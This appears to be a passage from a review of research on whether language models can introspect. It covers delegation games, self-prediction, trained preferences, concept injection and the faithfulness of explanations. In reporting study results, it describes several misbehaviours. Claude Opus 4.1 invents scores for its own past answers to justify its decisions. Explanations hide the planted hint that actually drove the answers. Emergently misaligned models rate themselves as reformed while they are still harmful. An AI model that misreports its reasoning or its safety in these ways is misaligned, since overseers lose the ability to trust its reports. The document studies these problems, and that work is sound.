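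*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting models, describes a way to test whether a model uses a carry that a probe can decode. Researchers take whatever they believe represents the carry in 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and insert it into the calculation of 17 + 25. If they have found the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, made such swaps in Olmo-3-7B. Probes decoded the carries well, but across 64 pairs of sums, one way of swapping them produced the predicted answer at most 12.5% of the time, and another never did. Dalton notes that the model may spread the carry across many places or encode it in a form that these methods miss.

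The interventions on Haiku described above don't settle the matter either. Since 6 plus 9 and 9 plus 9 both carry a 1, the school method also predicts that changing the 6 to a 9 will give 98. A more telling experiment would replace the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "1 plus 2". If Haiku uses the school method, the answer should be 83, because 1 plus 2 leaves nothing to carry. If it combines a last digit with a separate estimate of size, the answer should be 93, because the estimate would still be near 92.

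Carrying matters more when a model writes out its working. Dalton blocked the model's access to single statements in its own written reasoning. In the fully trained version of Olmo, blocking statements about carries changed later predictions more than blocking random statements did. So a model that has added in writing and then says it carried the one is probably right. But anyone who read the working could say the same, which means this would not be privileged access.

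### What the question asks for

"How did you get that?" is often a request for a justification. A teacher who asks it wants to see steps that lead to 95, and Haiku's reply provides them. The model may do the calculation taught in school as it writes the reply, one step per phrase. On this reading, the reply is a sound derivation of 95, but it is a mistake to treat it as a report on the earlier calculation.

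Researchers could remove the ambiguity by asking which process produced the one-word answer and offering fixed options. These should include the true mechanism, the school method, and false methods that sound plausible for a computer, such as converting the numbers to binary. The order of the options should vary, since Kim and Moon's vision models tended to pick whichever came first. They should also ask how a person and a different AI model would add the numbers, because a model might pick the right option based on descriptions of AI in its training data.

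Another approach is to ask the model which sums it is likely to get wrong. For example, 344 + 254 and 322 + 231 should be about equally easy for someone using the school method, because neither involves carrying. But the last two digits add up to 98 in the first sum and 53 in the second. If a model adds as Wen and colleagues describe, it is more likely to get the first sum wrong, because 98 is so close to 100, where a carry would occur. Current models would get both right, but researchers could use much longer numbers of this kind and compare the model's predictions with its actual errors. This would turn a question about method into a divergent item with a checkable answer.

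It would be unfair to expect a model to list its features, since people can't say which of their neurons were active when they remembered that 6 plus 9 is 15. But a correct answer doesn't have to mention features. "I estimated about 92 and worked out that it ends in 5" is as simple as the school account, and a person who added that way could say so. A model with no access to its method could also say that it doesn't know. Haiku instead gave a specific, confident account that was apparently wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did the same, so the error doesn't set models apart from people.

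Researchers could test whether a model's reports depend on its method by training two copies to reach the same sums by different known procedures, without any text describing either one, and asking each copy how it adds. If both described the school method, imitation would be the much more likely explanation. If each described its own procedure, imitation of human text would not explain the reports, at least for those models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a related design, in which the experimenters alter a known internal component and ask the model what changed, so they already know the right answer.

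### Explanations that predict behaviour

Models' explanations of their decisions can be useful even if their accounts of arithmetic are wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make and explain decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Five other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, which differed in at most two details for most tasks. They made each prediction with and without the explanation, for 7,000 pairs of cases in all. The researchers measured the benefit as

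gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would have a gain of 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model that gave the explanation.

Any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations were better, but not by much:

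| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

An outside observer could thus provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues interpret the rest as privileged access. They acknowledge that some of it may come from the reasoning a model writes before answering, which the outside models did not see. However, Gemma 3 writes no such reasoning and still had a small advantage.

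This advantage could also arise because the same beliefs shape a model's decisions and its explanations. A model that gives unusual weight to cholesterol will tend to diagnose heart disease from cholesterol and also to write that cholesterol matters. Its explanation would then predict its decisions better than another model's explanation would, even if the model had no information about how it reached a particular diagnosis.

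The explanations were also sometimes badly wrong. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

These results don't conflict with the addition case, because a false account of a mechanism can still predict behaviour well. Someone who believes that Haiku carries the one will expect it to answer 84 to 27 + 57, and will usually be right, because every correct method of addition gives the same answers. The false account predicts wrongly only where the methods differ, such as in which sums the model gets wrong or what happens when researchers alter a feature. The explanations in Mayne and colleagues'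 test were also of a different kind, since they described which facts about a patient or an employee affected the decision. A model could report this accurately even if it had no information about how it combined those facts.

### Testing whether an explanation draws on the original calculation

The real cause of a model's answer may influence its explanation even when the explanation doesn't mention it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert's opinion in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did in 6.4%.

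Researchers often take three kinds of internal evidence to show that an explanation draws on the cause of the answer:

- A few components of the network account for most of the effect.
- Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage changes the explanation.
- A probe can read the cause from the activations.

Eftekharizadeh argues that each of these could occur even if the model made no use of the cause when explaining itself. Copying in any foreign activations, for instance, may disturb the explanation. The paper therefore proposes that researchers compare every such effect with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the cause:

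specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

In the most striking case, a direction in one model's activations almost perfectly tracked which option the expert had named (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Changing the activations along that direction affected the explanation stage more than changing them along random directions did, but most of the effect had nothing to do with which option the expert had named. When Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and found a new direction by the same procedure, changes along it produced 61% to 76% of the effect. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the result is ambiguous because the real and control changes differed in size.

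Under the proposed standard, researchers must at least show an effect beyond the control to claim that an explanation uses the cause. If they can't, they may conclude only that such use is "not established", since the model might use the information by a route they didn't test.

By this standard, the addition case is good evidence that the model misdescribed its calculation, but not that it was imitating human explanations, which is the usual conclusion. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues describe for the conversation traces how the model produced the answer, 95, not how it produced the later sentence about carrying. The imitation is inferred from that sentence's wording and from how models learn. To test for it directly, researchers could copy the last-digit and size features from other sums into the model as it explains itself. They could then check whether its explanation changes more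 than it does after equally large changes that carry no information about the calculation.

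## Letting a model answer or hand the question over

A model's stated confidence may be only a stock phrase, so some researchers instead let the model decide whether to answer each question, and check whether it turns down the ones it would have got wrong. They borrow the method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence.

In the standard opt-out test, an animal faces a series of problems and may decline any of them. As Watson (2024) explains in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, declining earns a fixed reward, while solving the problem earns a larger one. If a solution is worth R food pellets, declining is worth f and a failed attempt is worth nothing, an animal with probability p of success does better by attempting the problem whenever

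p × R > f

An animal that gets three pellets for solving a problem, one for declining it and none for failing should attempt any problem it has more than a one-in-three chance of solving. If it mostly declines the problems it would have failed, it behaves as if it can tell them from the ones it would have solved. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* lists dolphins, rats, rhesus macaques, chimpanzees, orangutans and western scrub jays among the species with some evidence of such abilities.

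An animal could also decline because of something anyone can see. If it has learned that dim pictures usually go badly, it can skip them without assessing its own chances. Researchers therefore want the behaviour to come from cues that are private to the animal, a requirement that *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* describes as necessary for any kind of metacognition (knowledge of one's own knowledge). A language model has many more public cues to use, since it has read what people find difficult, so the experimenter still has to control for them.

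### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out test for 17 language models released between early 2024 and August 2025. The questions were 447 hard science problems that require reasoning and 500 obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The game works as follows:

1. The model answers every question with no option to decline. This baseline test records which ones it gets right.
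2. The model sees 50 other questions from the same set, with its own answers and a record of which ones a simulated teammate got right.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. The aim is to get as many right as possible between them.

The model can infer from the teammate's record how hard the questions are, which may differ from what it learned in training. The record also helps it decide when to delegate, because handing over a question makes more sense when the teammate is skilled. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was more accurate.

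If a model can judge its own chances, it should answer the questions it got right at baseline and delegate the ones it got wrong. Surface cues could produce the same pattern, so Ackerman calculated the partial correlation between the decision to answer and the baseline result, with controls that included the question's topic, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science problems, human ratings of difficulty. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

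A model's estimates of how hard questions are for people are often wrong, but they suit this test because a model that imitates people would act on its own beliefs about what people find hard.

The highest partial correlation for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3. If a model got half the questions right at baseline and chose to answer half of them, an ordinary correlation of 0.3 would mean that its decision matched its baseline result 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many models had statistically significant correlations, but few had them on all four sets. Correlations tended to be higher for newer and more capable models.

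These figures may understate how well models use their confidence. A model that acts on its confidence will still delegate the wrong questions if that confidence is a bad guide to its accuracy. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with how uncertain the model had been at baseline, measured as the entropy of its probabilities for the four options:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

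Entropy is 2 bits when all four options are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits when one option has 97% and the others 1% each. With the same controls, the partial correlation between entropy and the decision to answer or hand the question over reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

A model might delegate when it is uncertain without assessing its own uncertainty, because in the basic game it chooses between delegating and the possible answers in a single step. Suppose delegation always gets 30% of the probability. If one answer gets 60%, the model gives that answer. If the remaining 70% is spread evenly over four answers, each gets 17.5% and the model delegates. To rule this out, Ackerman had some models first choose only between answering and delegating, and showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The correlation between uncertainty and delegation generally remained but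 was smaller.

Surface cues often predicted whether a model would delegate a question at least as well as the model's accuracy or uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. They seem to have picked up from people the belief that exact figures are hard to remember. Even so, the models' decisions in the game mostly followed surface cues less closely, and their own uncertainty more closely, than their stated confidence did when Ackerman asked for it.

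Models gained little from the option to delegate. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the better of two fixed strategies, always answering and always delegating, and it did so on only two of the four question sets (by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points). Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions, and its explanations support the case for ignoring self-reports. It had not been told how many of its own 50 answers were right, but it stated on one question that it had got 11 right and on another that it had got 32, and it used these invented scores to justify its choices.

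### Altering the model's confidence

A correlation can't establish that confidence causes a model to decline, even after controls. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested for a causal effect by changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it decided whether to answer factual questions. The experimenters found a direction that separated high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones, then pushed the activations along it. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

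This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining. A direction based on that difference partly represents the tendency to decline, so steering the model along it would change how often the model declined even if the model didn't use confidence to decide.

Declining questions also raised accuracy only slightly. The push towards low confidence made Gemma answer only a third of the questions, and it got 59.2% of those right, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly all of them. In another part of the study, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. GPT-4o may have declined some questions because the prompt warned that some might have no correct answer, though all of them had one.

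Training can strengthen the connection between a model's confidence and its decisions. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that training Llama-3.1-8B on the Delegate Game, with labels only for whether to answer or delegate, also made its stated confidence match its uncertainty about its answers more closely. At least after training, the model's decisions and self-reports seem to depend partly on the same information.

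### Why models have no advantage on factual questions

People often seem to know at once whether they can recall a fact, but may have to start on a reasoning problem before they can tell whether they will solve it. The models in the Delegate Game were no better at choosing which factual questions to answer than at choosing which reasoning problems to answer. Ackerman's slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 list this as a difference from "the expected human pattern". No people played the game, so nobody has shown that they would follow that pattern on these questions.

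Even if people have this advantage, its absence in models is hardly evidence against imitation. The advantage presumably comes from a signal in a person's memory, and a model can't acquire that signal by copying what people write about which questions are hard. Imitation might make a model act more confident about facts, but it wouldn't make the model better at telling which facts it knows. A model with self-knowledge wouldn't necessarily have an advantage on facts either, since it could have accurate information about its chances of answering correctly without a separate system for recalling facts.

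The correlations are also so weak that the test could miss a real difference between them. With about 500 questions of each type, chance would typically move the gap between one model's two correlations by about 0.065, which is large when the correlations are at most 0.3. Combining 17 models makes a real difference easier to detect, but only if their gaps go in the same direction.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same game, shows that a difference of this kind can come from the question format. Eight of 11 models beat their baseline accuracy on the multiple-choice reasoning problems they chose to answer, while only two did so on the short-answer factual questions, which looked like the reverse of the human pattern. Several of the models that failed on the factual questions succeeded when these were made multiple-choice, and models did worse on the reasoning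 problems when these were made short-answer.

A correlation remains after controlling for each model's estimate of human success, which is better evidence against imitation of people. It doesn't rule out the AI-text explanation, because Ackerman did not control for how well other models did on the same questions.

### The Second Chance Game

A model could judge that it will probably get a question right without being able to predict which answer it will give. Ackerman used the Second Chance Game to test whether models can predict their own answers. He shows the model a question from the baseline test, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, and instructs it to choose a different one. The feedback may be false, and the prompt doesn't show the earlier answer. To follow the instruction, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

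Any change of wording can change some answers, so in a control condition the message said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission and asked the model to choose again. The score is

lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (1 − change rate in the control)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 44% in the game, its lift is 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.3. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would have a lift of 1. The highest lift was about 0.5, and again newer and larger models tended to do better.

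Models could raise their scores without predicting their answers, for instance by picking at random, choosing an implausible option or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked for signs of these strategies in the models that reveal probabilities. Only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini could none of these strategies explain the results on both question sets. When these models changed an answer, they chose the option that had been second most likely at baseline more often than chance, and they were no less certain overall than before.

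Random guessing would have changed 75% of the answers to four-option questions, and every model changed far fewer. Models also changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. A model that could predict its own answers should show the opposite pattern, because the answers it is sure of should be the easiest to predict and avoid. The result fits a simpler process, in which the instruction to avoid an answer slightly lowers the probability of the model's top choice, and so changes the answer only when another option was almost as likely.

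Models often give the same wrong answers, so a model could also succeed by avoiding the answer that most AI systems would give. To check this, researchers could take questions that two models had answered differently and test whether each model avoids its own answer more than the other's.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) compared 28 models with only ten people in a text game where characters move objects between containers in a room. In one task, the player has to notice that its own information may be out of date because it left the room, and ask a teammate. People did about as well on this task as on tasks about what others know. When models had to act without reasoning first, the newest matched people at judging what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance at judging what they themselves knew. With written reasoning, several recent models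 matched people on both. But the game tests a narrow kind of self-knowledge, because the story contains everything the player needs and "you" could be any character in it.

### Coding contracts and long software tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, combined stated confidence with decisions that had a price. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python problems, without solving them. They turned reasoning off, since a model could otherwise work out the solution before giving its estimate. They measured overconfidence as

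overconfidence = average stated probability of success − actual success rate

and scored discrimination in the same way as Ferdous did for vision models. Every model was overconfident. Most discriminated better than chance, but only in the Claude family did more capable models tend to do better on both measures.

The models then worked as contractors. They received nine offers in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code, and they saw the result of each contract they accepted. Half the tasks were ones that the model could solve, so

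expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every contract makes nothing on average, while one that chooses perfectly makes 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones makes 15 cents per contract.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract than at the start, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling the tasks apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, accepted about half of the offers from the fifth contract onwards. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. After repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

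For most of the models, Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so no task was hard for one model and easy for another. A model could have earned the maximum profit by knowing only which tasks are hard for AI systems in general, so even a high profit would not have been evidence that it had information about itself in particular.

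The models' decisions closely matched their stated probabilities. Each model accepted most contracts above some level of confidence and declined most below it, which Barkan and colleagues take as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. However, the model had to state its probability and then its decision in the same reply, so it could have based the decision on the number it had just written. Ackerman's game avoids this problem because the model never states a probability.

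In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to fix 499 real software problems, using up to 70 tool calls on each. After every call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem.

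The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first made them better at telling successes from failures. They then slowly became more confident on tasks they would fail, and ended up worse at telling the two apart than when they started. We would expect this if their estimates depended on how much work they had visibly done, since a patch grows whether or not it is right. Most of the OpenAI models, however, got better at telling successes from failures as they worked. Reasoning models were no better than the others on either measure.

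Newer models are still overconfident about agentic work. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before they took any action. The average forecast was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated of them, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, success rates fell more than forecasts did, and the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. However, the strongest proprietary models in Kim and Moon's study underestimated how well they see.

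### Wagers and the direction of human effects

In a wagering test, the subject bets on each answer instead of declining. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes one among 13 psychological tasks adapted to text and given to 54 open-weight models. The model judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar, and bet one or two sweets on each judgement. Thirty-seven of the models always made the same bet, and 29 of those always bet low. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7% of the strings correctly and always bet low. If a right answer wins the bet and a wrong one loses it, a model that accurate should nearly always bet high.

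These bets mostly reflect how the options are labelled. Hou and colleagues reran 51 of the models with the bets labelled A and B, then swapped the labels. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for, and only seven reliably switched letters to keep the same bet. A model could also favour or avoid the delegation option in Ackerman's game because of how that option is labelled. Such a constant preference would hide a confidence signal but could not create one, because the partial correlation depends on which questions the model delegates.

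The models had information about which answers were right. On a set of general-knowledge questions, their stated confidence scored 0.57 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and people scored 0.71. The probabilities scored 0.76 in the 41 models whose answer probabilities Hou and colleagues could best compare. Kim and Moon found the same gap between probabilities and words in vision models.

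Many of the psychological tasks compare an easier condition with a harder one, and a model can show the same effect as people for a different reason. In one memory task, the subject sees a series of letters and has to say whether the current one matches the letter two places back. Both people and models wrongly reported a match more often for lures, letters designed to be confused with a match, than for ordinary letters. But the models also wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people, so many of them were apparently not doing the task that people do.

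Two unrelated processes will agree on the direction of a difference half the time by chance, and more often when one condition is harder for almost anyone. The size of the effect and the kinds of error are better evidence of whether the processes are alike. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word, which may name another colour. In the text version, a label gives the colour. When the word conflicted with the colour, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% for people and from 93% to 56% for models. Models gave the word instead of the colour on 38% of these trials, compared with 4% for people.

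Hou and colleagues took the human figures from earlier studies and did not test people on the text versions, so some of these gaps may come from the change of format. The gaps also vary with model size. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra errors on conflicting Stroop trials were close to the human level, but false matches in the memory task were at least as common as in the smaller models.

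## Behaviour and internal states put into a model by experimenters

The opt-out games, like most earlier tests, used strengths and weaknesses that models already have, and a model may have read about those in training. Researchers can instead train a new habit into a model, such as choosing quiet washing machines for an invented customer. The model's earlier training text can't contain that fact, so a model that reports the habit can't be repeating what people write about themselves or about AI. The same is true of a pattern that an experimenter adds to a model's activations while it runs. With both methods, researchers can create a divergence instead of looking for one, and they know what a true self-report would be because they caused what it describes.

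### Predicting one's own answers

Much of this work builds on a design first used to study behaviour the models already had. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might answer Togo when asked which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji. In the matching hypothetical question, the researchers ask for the second character of the answer the model would give, which in this case is "o". The model has to reply without first writing out the country. In other hypothetical questions, they ask whether a number the model gave would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

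The comparison has three steps:

1. The researchers train one model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, with the right answers taken from its own behaviour.
2. They train a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the first model.
3. Both models predict the first model's answers on sets of questions that neither saw in training.

Training a model on its own record also changes the behaviour it is learning to predict, as Blandfort and Pawar found too. The second model therefore learned from answers the first model gave after that training.

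| Model whose answers they predicted | Its own predictions before training | Its own predictions after training | The other model's predictions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama but predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama did. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 of them. General knowledge of AI systems can't easily explain a difference of 13 to 17 points, because the model predicting another presumably had that knowledge too, along with thousands of examples of the other's behaviour. For the older GPT-3.5, however, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 points.

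In a follow-up, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 plain questions with answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training included no hypothetical questions. It also changed the model's answers to other questions. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. For yes-or-no properties, where every prediction must match one or the other, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 76% of cases for ethical stance and 66% for whether the answer would be among certain options.

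The model was therefore not just repeating a stored description of its earlier behaviour. But it had been given 1,000 of Claude's answers, and could have learned from them what its new answers would tend to be like.

Several harder predictions defeated most of the models. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the name of a story's main character, the length of a reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or whether a biasing hint would sway them. They also failed to predict whether their answer to a question would be correct, which is the kind of self-report that the tests of vision and difficulty required. Binder and colleagues suggest that predicting such properties requires a model to simulate too much text in one step. This explanation is plausible for stories and reviews, but less so for correctness, since the answer to a factual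 question can be a single word.

### Whether the model only answers the plain question

Critics object that training may have taught the models to ignore the words "suppose you were asked". A model would then treat the hypothetical question as "What is the second letter of the next country?", a two-step puzzle that isn't about the model. It would predict its own answers better than other models do only because any model's answers match each other more than they match another model's.

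Binder and colleagues reply that models did poorly on these questions before training, so a hypothetical question can't be just a rewording of the plain one. They also point out that the facts differ between models. Any country could follow Fiji, so the right answer depends on what this particular model would say, and a second model can't predict that even after extensive training. They propose that the likely mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and then extracts the second letter.

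The first reply is weak because the objection is about what the training taught. The second is better, but it leaves the two sides describing nearly the same process and disagreeing about whether to call it introspection. Singh and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that self-simulation gives a model privileged access but involves no second-order computation, because the model uses its first-order answer without representing anything about it.

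Self-simulation could let a model predict what it will answer, but not whether the answer is right, so it would help little with reports about ability. Similarly, someone who imagines sitting an exam learns little about their score unless they can also mark the paper. This limit may be why the models could predict a letter of their answer but not its correctness.

### Newly trained habits and preferences

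Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, without describing the habit. The models could sometimes describe the habit when asked, with no examples in the prompt. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable unless researchers train it further.

A correct description of a new habit can't come from older writing about people or AI. But it may not involve privileged access, since anyone who read the training examples could draw the same conclusion. Binder and colleagues exclude such cases by counting only facts that a model could not have derived from its training data. Another, shallower explanation is that training on bold choices makes the model more likely to use words like "bold" in all its answers. To rule that out, researchers also have to ask the model about somebody else.

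Random preferences make a stricter test, because nobody can guess them from common sense. Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team invented 100 characters, each choosing among items such as condos or refrigerators. For each character, they gave the items' five attributes random weights between −100 and 100. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 example choices that followed these weights without stating them. In separate sessions, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their actual choices, while reports from models without this training barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01).

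*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* used the same task to find out when accurate reports appear. As its largest model, Qwen3-32B, trained on the choices, it learned to choose well long before it could say how it was choosing:

| | Step 1,000 of training | Step 3,000 of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of choices with the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of self-reports with choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

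The smaller Qwen3 models chose about as well but never learned to report the new preferences. The 4B and 8B models even tended to report the opposite of the preferences their choices showed. So a model can act consistently on a preference and still misdescribe it.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* suggests that the reports improve once the model stores its preferences in earlier layers, where the parts that produce descriptions can use them. In a test of this idea, Qwen3-14B gave much better reports when the experimenters trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers than when they trained all of them.

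The same study compared the trained components that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. We would expect this if accurate reports draw on the same information as the choices. But the experimenters built all the accurate models on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version. The gap may therefore reflect some other difference between the two versions, and the 32 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem.

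### Self-reports after training a habit away

If a model's self-report depends on a habit, it should change again when researchers remove the habit. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained the models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which is known to make models harmful in unrelated ways, such as insulting people or giving dangerous advice. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they scored the models' behaviour on 320 provocative prompts and had the models rate themselves on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest.

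| Average score (0 = harmless, 1 = harmful) | After harmful training | After training back |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia: behaviour | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: behaviour | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Before this training, both behaviour and self-ratings were close to zero. The two correlated at 0.79 across 15 versions of the models. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get useful information about a model's safety by asking the model.

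The trivia models are a reason for caution, because training them back reduced their self-rated harmfulness by about three-quarters but their harmful behaviour by only about 40%. The largest model did recover (from 0.80 to 0.18), but the two smaller ones remained fairly harmful while describing themselves as much improved. The two scores aren't on the same scale, since the behaviour score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Even so, a developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining had worked.

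The models may also have been playing a role. A model playing a villain will give harmful advice and also call itself evil. Its self-rating would then come from the role and would not depend on how it had behaved. Training it back could restore the helpful assistant's usual self-description before fully restoring its behaviour, which would produce the gap in the smaller models.

### Adding a concept to a model's activations

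Trained habits last, but experimenters can also create a state that exists only during a single conversation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey did this with a technique called concept injection. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the resulting pattern v to the activations h at one layer, multiplied by a strength α:

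h′ = h + α × v

He told the model that he could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. If he had instead asked what the model was thinking about, it might have begun "I am thinking about" and added "bread" only because the injection made that word likely.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they hadn't just made it more agreeable. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) applies a similar check to small open models, using questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and finds that their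 "yes" answers to the injection question are confounded with a general shift towards "yes".

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to an ordinary self-report. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations at a point before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So its report about its intention depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text.

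### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concept.

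Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice that something has happened and then make up a plausible story about it. They also found that the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it did distinguish the two, an injection made it claim in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands. It detected injections more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of introspection, but it is weaker than the raw detection rates suggest.

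At least one model does better at naming the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models while showing them a blank grey image. Gemma 3 27B used the exact word for the injected concept in 31% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, compared with 3% when asked only for the first word that came to mind, so the injection alone didn't explain the correct answers. None of the other five models showed this advantage.

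### What happens inside the model

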